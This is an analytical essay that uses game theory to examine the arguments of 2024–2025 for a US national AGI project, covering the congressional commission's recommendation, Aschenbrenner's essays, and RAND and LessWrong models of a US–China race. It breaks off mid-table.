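# Game assumptions behind arguments for a United States national AGI project

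## What is a national AGI project, and what games can describe a race to AGI?

A national AGI project is a programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the US government would fund and direct, regardless of who owned the laboratories. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 and 2025, several writers and a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for such a project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They describe a race between the United States and China in which whoever reaches AGI first wins nearly everything, and a secure American lead would end the contest. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes several situations that might fit this description, and they call for quite different policies.

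### What the project would build and who would run it

Definitions of AGI differ in their details. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe it as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all of the tasks that matter to an economy or a military. Their model of the race also requires AGI to be a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs. This requirement matters because if the value of AI rises smoothly with each new system, there is no finish line, and it is hard to say what "first" would mean.

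Superintelligence (sometimes shortened to ASI) is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Claims about overwhelming military power usually make more sense for superintelligence than for AGI, so an argument that starts with AGI and ends with superintelligence needs the premise that AGI will lead to superintelligence before the rival can catch up.

The government's role in a national AGI project could be small or very large. Under large contracts, the federal government pays companies for computing capacity or finished systems, perhaps on condition that they tighten security, but the companies still decide what to build and how fast. In a single directed programme, one public authority sets the goal and schedule, pools staff and computing, and controls who may see the results, though private firms may still own and operate much of the equipment. Under nationalisation, the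 most extensive form of government involvement, the state owns the AI companies or takes full control of them. People who call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" can mean almost any of these arrangements, and an argument for large contracts does not by itself support government ownership.

The original Manhattan Project fell in the middle, because the government owned the plants and set the aims while private contractors did much of the work. The US Army took charge of the work on an atomic bomb in 1942 and ran it until the end of 1946, under General Leslie Groves, at a cost of about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, other companies operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The project was so secret that most of its workforce, more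 than 100,000 people at its peak, did not know what they were making. The first test took place in July 1945, and the United States was the only nuclear power until 1949.

Advocates understandably choose the Manhattan Project as a comparison because it began in fear that Germany would get the bomb first, turned recent physics into a weapon in about three years, and gave the United States a weapon no other country had. The German programme turned out to be far behind, which fits their case less well. The Apollo programme was also large, public and fast, but landing on the Moon gave the United States no power to stop other countries from doing the same.

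### Two countries, two moves

The simplest model of the race has two players, the United States and China. Each can race, which means developing AGI faster but less safely, or hold back. Abraham and colleagues use nearly the same pair, an "accelerated" strategy that gives less priority to reducing risk and a "baseline" strategy that does not. They also assume that countries guide their firms' choices. This simplifies the situation in the United States, where companies set much of the pace, though a national project is partly a proposal to have the government guide those choices.

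If two countries can each race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes. For either country, these are racing alone, both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. A payoff is how much a player values an outcome. For most purposes, it is enough to rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The ranking reflects the player's own preferences, not an outside observer's. Zagare's *Game Theory* points out that a player can act rationally on its own ranking and still be badly misinformed about the world. A government that sees no danger of losing control of an AI system will rank "both race" higher than a government that fears this, and both may choose sensibly given their own rankings.

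An analysis of a race between two countries has to consider all four outcomes. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprints part of a 1903 British memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three cases: Britain builds a line alone, Russia builds one alone, or both build. He favoured building because being the only side without a railway was much the worst of these. He never considered that neither side might build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. An argument about AGI that compares only "we win", "they win" and "both race" likewise omits the case in which neither side races.

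A dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Such a pair is stable, but it can be bad for both players.

The table ranks the outcomes for one country and supposes that the other country ranks them in the same way.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
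|---|---|---|---|---|
| I race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| I hold back alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dominant strategy | Race | None | None | Race |
| Nash equilibria | Both race | One races and the other holds back (two equilibria, one for each racer) | Both hold back; both race | Both race |
| Advice to a player | Race, unless something can enforce restraint | Stand firm, and yield if the rival will not | Build trust | Race, and do not bargain |

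### What each game advises

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If Washington expects Beijing to hold back, racing brings it 4 and holding back brings 3. If it expects Beijing to race, racing brings 2 and holding back brings 1. Racing is therefore better for Washington in either case, and the same is true for Beijing. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Zagare uses the same ranks for an arms race between two states. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because each side would do better to break it. Something that changes the ranks could help, such as a penalty for cheating heavy enough to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

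Deadlock produces the same behaviour for a different reason. Each country prefers a race to mutual restraint. Stanford's *Other Dilemmas* illustrates it with payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and 0 for cooperating alone, and gives the example of countries that fail to reach arms control agreements because they do not want to disarm. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applies it to the Cold War, arguing that if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred arms racing to arms control, conflict was inevitable and talk of cooperation had no meaning. One country with this preference is enough to rule out a deal, since no form of mutual restraint would leave both better off. Oye advises scholars who observe a conflict to suspect deadlock before they ask why two states failed to realise a common interest, because the states may not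 have had one.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. Similarly, a country in a stag hunt wants to hold back if its rival does, and races only because it fears being left behind. Jervis notes that the only incentives to defect in a stag hunt are defensive, while a prisoner's dilemma also has offensive ones. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of two armies on either side of a border. Neither state wants to attack, and both would be safer from accidents if both withdrew, but neither wants to withdraw alone. Inspection is very valuable in such a case because all that the two states lack is confidence about what the other is doing.

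Chicken comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two worst outcomes, because yielding to a rival who races is now better than both sides racing. A country that is sure its rival will race should therefore hold back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it should race. This gives each side a reason to convince the other that it will never yield. Jervis lists tactics for this, including making binding commitments and pretending not to understand the situation. For AGI, the "crash" might be a war between the two countries or an AI system that neither can control.

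The prisoner's dilemma and chicken have been used longer to study international politics. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) cites Glenn Snyder's 1971 article as a review of how scholars had applied the two games. Abraham and colleagues count Snyder among those who showed how countries lock themselves into bad outcomes that none can escape by acting alone.

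"Both race" is an equilibrium in three of the four games in the table, so seeing two countries race does little to show which game they are in. They may prefer to race, or each may be unable to trust a promise that the other would gain by breaking, or both may want restraint but not believe each other. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how each country ranks outcomes that have not happened, which has to be inferred from other evidence, such as what leaders say in private, what they spend and what they offer in negotiations.

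### What the ranks leave out

A ranking of outcomes shows which ones a country prefers, but not by how much. Oye holds that in a game played once, the size of the gaps between payoffs cannot, in theory, affect the chance of cooperation. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, where racing is best whatever the gaps. It seems too strong for the stag hunt when a player is unsure what the other will do. Clifton gives the stag hunt payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If holding back alone is worth −6 instead of 0, the ranking is unchanged and the game is still a stag hunt, but holding back is better only when *p* is above seven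 eighths.

As Jervis points out, a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to chase the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his friends. The American quarrel over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was also about how much the country would suffer by coming second. Opponents thought the US margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it can survive coming second; otherwise it has to act on a guess. So the belief that AGI will give its first owner everything pushes even countries that would prefer restraint towards racing.

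The gaps between payoffs matter in chicken too. Clifton's payoffs are 1 for racing alone, 0 for mutual restraint, −1 for yielding alone and −10 for the crash. Besides the two equilibria in the table, there is a third in which each side chooses at random. With these payoffs, each side races one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred, which may or may not be a small risk, depending on what the crash represents.

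Playing a game repeatedly can also change the advice. Oye argues that when the same players expect to meet again, cooperation becomes more likely in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. In chicken, cooperation may become less likely, because a driver who refuses to swerve earns a reputation that is useful later. The argument requires that one round not alter the payoffs of the next. Oye thinks military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack when offence has the advantage does not. A winner-takes-all AGI race would be more like the surprise attack, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish a cheat. If the advantage of coming first is temporary, decisions about AI are more like yearly military budgets.

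The two countries can also rank the outcomes differently. If one has the deadlock ranking and the other the stag hunt ranking, the deadlock country races whatever the other does. The stag hunt country sees this and races too, even though it would prefer that neither did. If the other country has the chicken ranking instead, it yields, and the deadlock country races alone and gets its best outcome. Much of the disagreement about a national project is about how China ranks the outcomes.

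### The security dilemma

Governments have to guess how other governments rank the possible outcomes, and a government's own preparations affect what others guess about it. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. China could similarly see a threat in an AGI programme that the United States built purely to avoid falling behind.

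Jervis thinks the security dilemma is most severe when leaders do not understand it. A government that knows its own aims are defensive tends to assume its rival knows this too. When the rival objects or arms in reply, the government takes the reaction as proof of aggression. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. Two states that reason this way can turn a stag hunt into an arms race, with each treating the other's buildup as evidence that its suspicions were right.

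Jervis takes the opposite mistake just as seriously. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. This policy would have suited a German leader who wanted security, but it failed because Hitler wanted something else.

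## What did the calls of 2024 and 2025 ask for, and what do they assume?

The most official call came in November 2024, in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American security. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted to approve the report, and they listed this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations.

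### What the commission recommended

Under that heading the commission asked for two things. One was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with matching funds, to pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government risks losing that money before the building has paid for itself. Multiyear contracts remove much of that risk.

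The other was a "DX" rating for supplies that AI needs. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can attach a rating to an order that matters for national defence, and suppliers must fill rated orders before ordinary ones. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so suppliers would have to fill a DX-rated order for chips or electrical equipment before commercial orders and most military ones.

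Under the commission's proposal, the companies would keep their owners, staff and separate research programmes, and no public authority would direct them. This set of large contracts is the mildest of the arrangements that people call a Manhattan Project for AI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been contracts with industry. Both did use contracts, but in the 1940s the government also owned the plants and set the aims, which the commission did not ask it to do for AI.

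The recommendation has no budget, no deadline and no requirement that the companies guard their work or test its safety. Its definition of the goal is also unclear. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but adds in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much closer to superintelligence. *Two Loops* (2026), the commission's March 2026 paper on China's open AI models, still used the 2024 definition. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that would surpass anything China had created, which the United States had already achieved by the commission's own account.

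### The evidence behind the recommendation

The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains the supporting analysis and gives AI about 25 pages. The commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, while each country had some advantages in data. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and the commission thought they were unlikely to catch up at scale on their own with current technology. Industry insiders told the *New York Times* in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in AI models. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said two months later that the gap was at least two years.

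There is also evidence of Chinese ambition. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion, and a 2017 government plan aimed to make China a leader in AI by 2030. The commission also cites a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 dealt directly with AI. Most of the AI contracts were for uses such as autonomous vehicles, surveillance and maintenance. The commission warns that the sample is old and small.

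All this supports the view that the two countries are competing hard over AI, but it does not address AGI, a term that appears only where the commission recommends racing to build it. The chapter's section on the military balance discusses faster data analysis, quicker battlefield decisions and better targeting. A reader could accept the whole chapter and conclude that the United States should instead tighten export controls and buy more drones.

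The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection on the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report for evidence and found none. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four and the United States had dozens.

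Lovely also listed technical mistakes that do appear in the commission's report. The commission refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT launched on GPT-3.5). It calls OpenAI "a closed model", though OpenAI is a company, and it writes that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". Lovely himself wrongly said the whole report has 344 endnotes, when the technology chapter alone has more than 600.

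The mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI checked the draft, which is embarrassing for a commission that wants a wartime effort on AI. The missing evidence matters more to the argument, because someone can misname a chatbot and still be right about where the technology is going. The lack of evidence does not prove that China was not racing, and the commission received classified briefings, some of which may have gone into a classified annex. But the omission is harder to excuse than the mistakes, because the commission's job is to warn Congress about China and it had good reason to print whatever evidence it could.

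Kuiken's interview comes closest to a reply, though he was not answering Lovely. He had told his fellow commissioners that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was. He said they should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is an argument from precaution, and it suggests that the recommendation did not depend on secret knowledge of a Chinese programme. The argument has some force, because in January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Americans with its quality. But the release showed that Chinese engineers were less far behind than expected, not what the Chinese government wanted. A rule of assuming the worst would also justify the programme whatever the evidence.

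Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control, an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He acknowledged "risks along the way", but his main answer was that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. That answer compares two of the possible outcomes but leaves out an AI that neither government controls and, like Nicholson's memorandum on the Persian railways, the case in which neither side builds.

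### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling very capable AI, made the fullest version of the case five months earlier, in a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. According to the chapter summaries in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten each year, or ten thousand in four years. He also counted gains from changes that let models use abilities they already have, such as turning a chatbot into an agent, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

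Superintelligence would follow because AGI could do AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million automated researchers making a decade's progress in a year, and he expects superintelligence by 2030.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner explains why coming first would matter so much. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He argues that if superintelligence packs decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could produce an equally lopsided victory.

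He then argues that the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile. This would be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overcome every rival's military, including its nuclear deterrent. The Gulf War does not support this step, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He relies instead on guesses about technologies that do not exist, and a deterrent can work even if only a few missiles survive.

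In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China could become competitive by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. He did not think China was already ahead, or even that its government had understood what was coming. But he thought American algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or 100 times bigger, and that security at the laboratories was so poor that China could take them. If it took the weights, it would have the finished system. He therefore puts so much stress on a secured lead, one that the United States has protected against theft and sabotage and that is too large for China to close in time.

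In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts how the government will respond to this. As AI systems become more alarming, officials start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by 2027 or 2028 one is under way. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading laboratories "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge.

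Aschenbrenner writes that his plan need not be "literal nationalization", and suggests a joint venture or a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. But Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes it as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That overstates the plan if he means government ownership, though the companies would lose their independence and the government would be in command.

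It is fair to read Aschenbrenner as an advocate of the project, although he presents his main claim as a prediction, "not normative, but descriptive". The same chapter has a section headed "Why The Project is the only way", and he ends the chapter by calling the project the only sane option.

He wants the government involved partly because he thinks a private company probably cannot prevent theft by Chinese intelligence at full effort, which he considers enough on its own to require a government project. He also thinks competing companies may neglect safety. Finally, he argues that no chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in the world, and he worries that one might use it to overthrow the US government. This last argument does not depend on China, so it supports public control of superintelligence without giving a reason to hurry.

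Aschenbrenner's plan ends with a deal between the United States and China. He thinks a treaty between equals is "fanciful", because either side could break it in secret and a lead of a few months might be decisive. He wants the United States to get about two years ahead. It could then pause for, say, six months to make sure its systems were under control, which it could not do with a two-month lead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and give up its own superintelligence programme. He wants the offer made then partly because a losing China might otherwise try to sabotage the American project by force.

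### Amodei and Altman

Two heads of AI companies, whom readers sometimes group with Aschenbrenner, also wrote in 2024 that democracies should lead in AI, but neither asked for a state project.

That October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, if only for a time, by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use the lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its rivals found it better to accept the bargain than to compete. This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's deal from strength. It differs in who builds the AI, since Amodei's plan doesn't require the companies to merge or the government to run them. In *The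 AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, so the race itself is controversial even without a government project.

In July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote a *Washington Post* article that presented the choice as one between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI" (Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, 2024). In an interview with Axios, he called for a US-led coalition and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

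Altman's proposals were modest by comparison. Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* reproduces several of them: American companies would strengthen their security with government help, public-private partnerships would build data centres and power supplies, and Washington would adopt a clear policy on exporting AI. Altman therefore saw the same danger of theft as Aschenbrenner and proposed that companies and government deal with it together. He also had a commercial interest in these proposals, since OpenAI would be among the main users of the new data centres.

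### The calls of 2025

Kuiken and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, gave their Axios interview in February 2025, while the commission was still promoting its report to Congress and the new administration. Schriver was less worried about light regulation than about the risk that the country might be "asleep at the switch" as China surged ahead.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a longer document published that spring, examines what a government project would need. It opens with the view that superintelligence could give "an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it", and says that people who believe this could be right. Its main concern is security. It describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party and argues that the security gaps need fixing whether or not the government launches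 a project. It is therefore at most a conditional call for one. If a company or a regulator could close the gaps, much of what the study asks for could be achieved without a Manhattan Project.

### The five premises

The advocates differ in what they say and how much they leave out, but a complete argument for a national AGI project needs something like these five premises.

1. AGI is near, and superintelligence will follow soon after it.
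2. The first country to arrive gains a decisive advantage.
3. China will race whatever the United States does.
4. A secured American lead ends the contest, or at least buys time for safety.
5. Only the government can secure that lead.

The table shows where the main authors stand on each. The commission's column includes remarks by individual commissioners.

| Premise | Commission | *Situational Awareness* | Amodei and Altman in 2024 |
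|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is near | No date given, and superintelligence not mentioned | "on the cusp of AGI, and superintelligence shortly thereafter" | Amodei: powerful AI possible by 2026. Altman: "The future continues to come at us fast" |
| 2. Decisive advantage | A lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power" | "complete dominance over those who don't" have it | Amodei: military superiority for the democracies. Altman: a choice between two kinds of future |
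| 3. China will race | Unstated in the report. Helberg: "China is racing towards AGI" | "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" | Rivalry assumed, with no firm claim about AGI |
| 4. A lead ends the race or buys time | Unstated. The goal is "U.S. AGI leadership" | "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" | Amodei: rivals eventually accept a bargain. Altman: unstated |
| 5. Only government can do it | Not claimed. Companies do the work under contract | "we will need the government" | Not claimed. Both leave development with companies |

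Only Aschenbrenner asserts all five premises. The commission made the most famous recommendation but defended the fewest premises. It may not need them all, because the contracts it recommended are a much smaller step than a merged national laboratory. Anyone who cites the commission in support of a single government project misrepresents what it proposed. Its chapter is also rather critical of state direction. It describes inefficiencies "inherent" in China's system and quotes researchers who found that most of the funds through which Beijing steers private investment fall short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management.

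Premise 2 has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that a country is better off reaching AGI first than second. Kuiken implies this in thinking it critical that the United States be "the first mover", and few people would deny it. The strong form, a much larger claim, is that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage. A government could accept the weak form and still expect to live with a rival that reached AGI a year later. Only the strong form makes coming second a catastrophe, and so gives even a country with stag hunt preferences a reason to race.

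Premise 3 matters most to the argument because it rules out two of the four outcomes. If China will race whatever the United States does, the United States can only race too or hold back alone, and racing is the better choice in every game except chicken. An advocate who is sure of premise 3 therefore has little reason to ask what China would prefer if the United States held back.

Yet Aschenbrenner's own account fits poorly with the premise that China will race whatever happens. He writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese government wakes up to AGI, and he expects mostly American developments to wake it: soaring AI revenues, companies worth $10 trillion, and computing clusters that cost a trillion dollars. On this account, China may race because the United States does. His deal raises a similar difficulty, because he expects China to stop once it sees that it cannot win. That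 leaves open whether conditions short of defeat would also persuade it to stop. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission supplied evidence of what China's government intends.

Premise 4 also contains two claims. The first is that a lead would give time for safety work, which requires the lead to be long enough and to belong to people who will use it for that work. The second is that a lead would end the contest, which requires China to be convinced that it has lost before it decides to attack the project. Only premise 5 concerns the form of the project. Amodei, for example, accepts most of the first four premises but would still leave AI development to companies.

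### Where premise 1 stands in late 2026

Premise 1 has gained the most support of the five since 2024. A mid-2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events. It lists AGI by 2027 and a government project by 2027 or 2028 as open, and investment growth as ahead of his projections. It marks as wrong his forecast that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead, because the best open Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. Dubach found in a separate review, which he updated in August 2026, that the technical forecasts had largely held up but most of the political ones had not come true.

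The scorecard left AGI open because no AI system had yet shown it could carry out research from start to finish by itself. Since then, AI has taken on a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research, under human supervision. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Many readers in 2024 found a forecast of AGI within a few years extravagant, but such a forecast is now ordinary. The second half of the premise, that superintelligence soon follows, is still a forecast, and Aschenbrenner's military argument depends on it.

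## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The answer depends on whether a country would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. If it would rather race alone, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and it gains by breaking an agreement to hold back even if it fully trusts the other side to keep it.

Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty assumes something like the prisoner's dilemma, because he expects either side to break out of an agreement if it can. Several authors have since modeled when this would be true.

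### RAND's model

Abraham and colleagues describe the stakes with four numbers. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, a smaller amount that reflects the benefits of adopting the technology later. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The last number, *c*, is the harm from racing, which covers uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. Both countries suffer this harm when AGI arrives if either of them has raced. The model assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI, so holding back means developing it more slowly and safely.

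Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. If the rival holds back, racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 1.6 on average. In general, this gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Racing also brings the cost *c*, which neither country would incur if both held back. If the gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In this example, raising *c* from 1 to 2 turns the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

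| Outcome for one country | Average payoff | With *c* = 1 | With *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I race alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both hold back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 4 |
| I hold back alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

If the rival races, a country loses *c* whatever it does. Racing still adds 1.6 to its payoff, so racing is the better reply however large *c* is, and mutual racing is an equilibrium in both columns. In this model, a shared fear of catastrophe can make a treaty hold, but it cannot stop a race when each side expects the other to race.

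That result depends on the assumption that one reckless country does all the damage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second reckless country might add to the damage. If it added enough, a country would do better to hold back when its rival raced, as in chicken, although they consider chicken unrealistic for AGI under their assumptions.

Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a comparison between the risks of haste and the first-mover advantage, but their formula is more favourable to restraint than this summary suggests. The first-mover advantage in the example is 8, but *c* only has to exceed 1.6, because racing improves a country's odds without guaranteeing a win. Even if haste made victory almost certain, the gain would be only about 4, since a cautious country already had an even chance. So a government can believe that AGI would be enormously valuable to whoever gets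 it first and still be in a stag hunt. To tell which game it is in, it also needs to know how much haste would improve its odds and how much harm haste would do.

The model rules out deadlock. When both countries race, their chances are the same as when both hold back, but each also loses *c*, so mutual racing is always worse. The formula omits the benefit that a government would see in mutual racing if it wanted AGI sooner, perhaps for medicine or economic growth. The model also leaves out attacks on the other country's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that when sabotage is allowed, both sides end up sabotaging each other.

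Since countries can change course as AI develops, Abraham and colleagues also model the race as a series of rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and if it does, the game ends with the payoffs in the table. Otherwise, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again whether to race. This lets a country punish the other side for racing, for example by holding back until the other side races and then racing in every later round.

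When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries play only once. Suppose that in a round without AGI, each country gets 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both race, and a country that races alone gets 1.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, lasting restraint is worth 15 to a country and cheating is worth about 10.6, because a country that cheats gives up many rounds of the higher payoff. If the chance is 90%, restraint is worth 6.1 and cheating 6.6. Advocates of a national project argue that the United States should hurry because AGI is near. Believing that AGI is near also weakens the case for restraint, because countries then expect few future rounds in which to benefit from it.

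In this example, both countries gain more from ordinary AI when both hold back than when both race. Abraham and colleagues treat this as a condition for long-term cooperation but offer no evidence for it. It may well be false, because faster development also brings better commercial products and military tools. If so, the interim gains are a further reason to race.

### How likely catastrophe has to be

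RAND's *c* combines the severity and probability of a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, treats them separately. In its model, both countries get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A country that wins the race and controls its system gains *W*, and the other country loses the same amount by default. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its system and both countries lose *D*. A country that races alone is certain to come first.

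Racing alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average. This is better than the payoff of 0 from mutual restraint only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the race is a stag hunt. A country that expects its rival to race always does better by racing too, as in RAND's model, because the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and catastrophe is worth −100. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10/110, or about 9%. If the chance is 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5, mutual restraint 0, mutual racing −5 and holding back alone −14.5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 15%, racing alone is worth −6.5, mutual racing −15 and holding back alone −23.5. Mutual restraint, still worth 0, is now the best outcome, so the game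 is a stag hunt.

The post answers Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who had argued that countries could not escape the race unless the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good. It falls to 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad as that, and to 1% for someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad. The author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more.

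A reader of the post replied that the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from catastrophe, since the winner could use all the resources within humanity's reach for its own ends. That would put the threshold at 50% or higher, according to Ash. The post's title is also too strong for its model, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the chance of catastrophe is below the threshold. The model does show that nobody can call the race a prisoner's dilemma without some estimate of that chance.

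Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether the United States would prefer racing while China holds back to mutual restraint. China wins in neither case, so the distinction does not depend on how terrible a Chinese victory would be, though much of the case for a national project is about that. The fear of losing does affect how much a country must trust its rival before it holds back.

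The figures so far assume that the two countries are equally likely to win if both race. Suppose instead that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. For this leader, a mutual race is worth 8(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophe. This is above 0 if *q* is below about 7.4%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Country with a 90% chance of winning | Country with a 10% chance of winning |
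|---|---|---|
| Below 7.4% | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7.4% to 9.1% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
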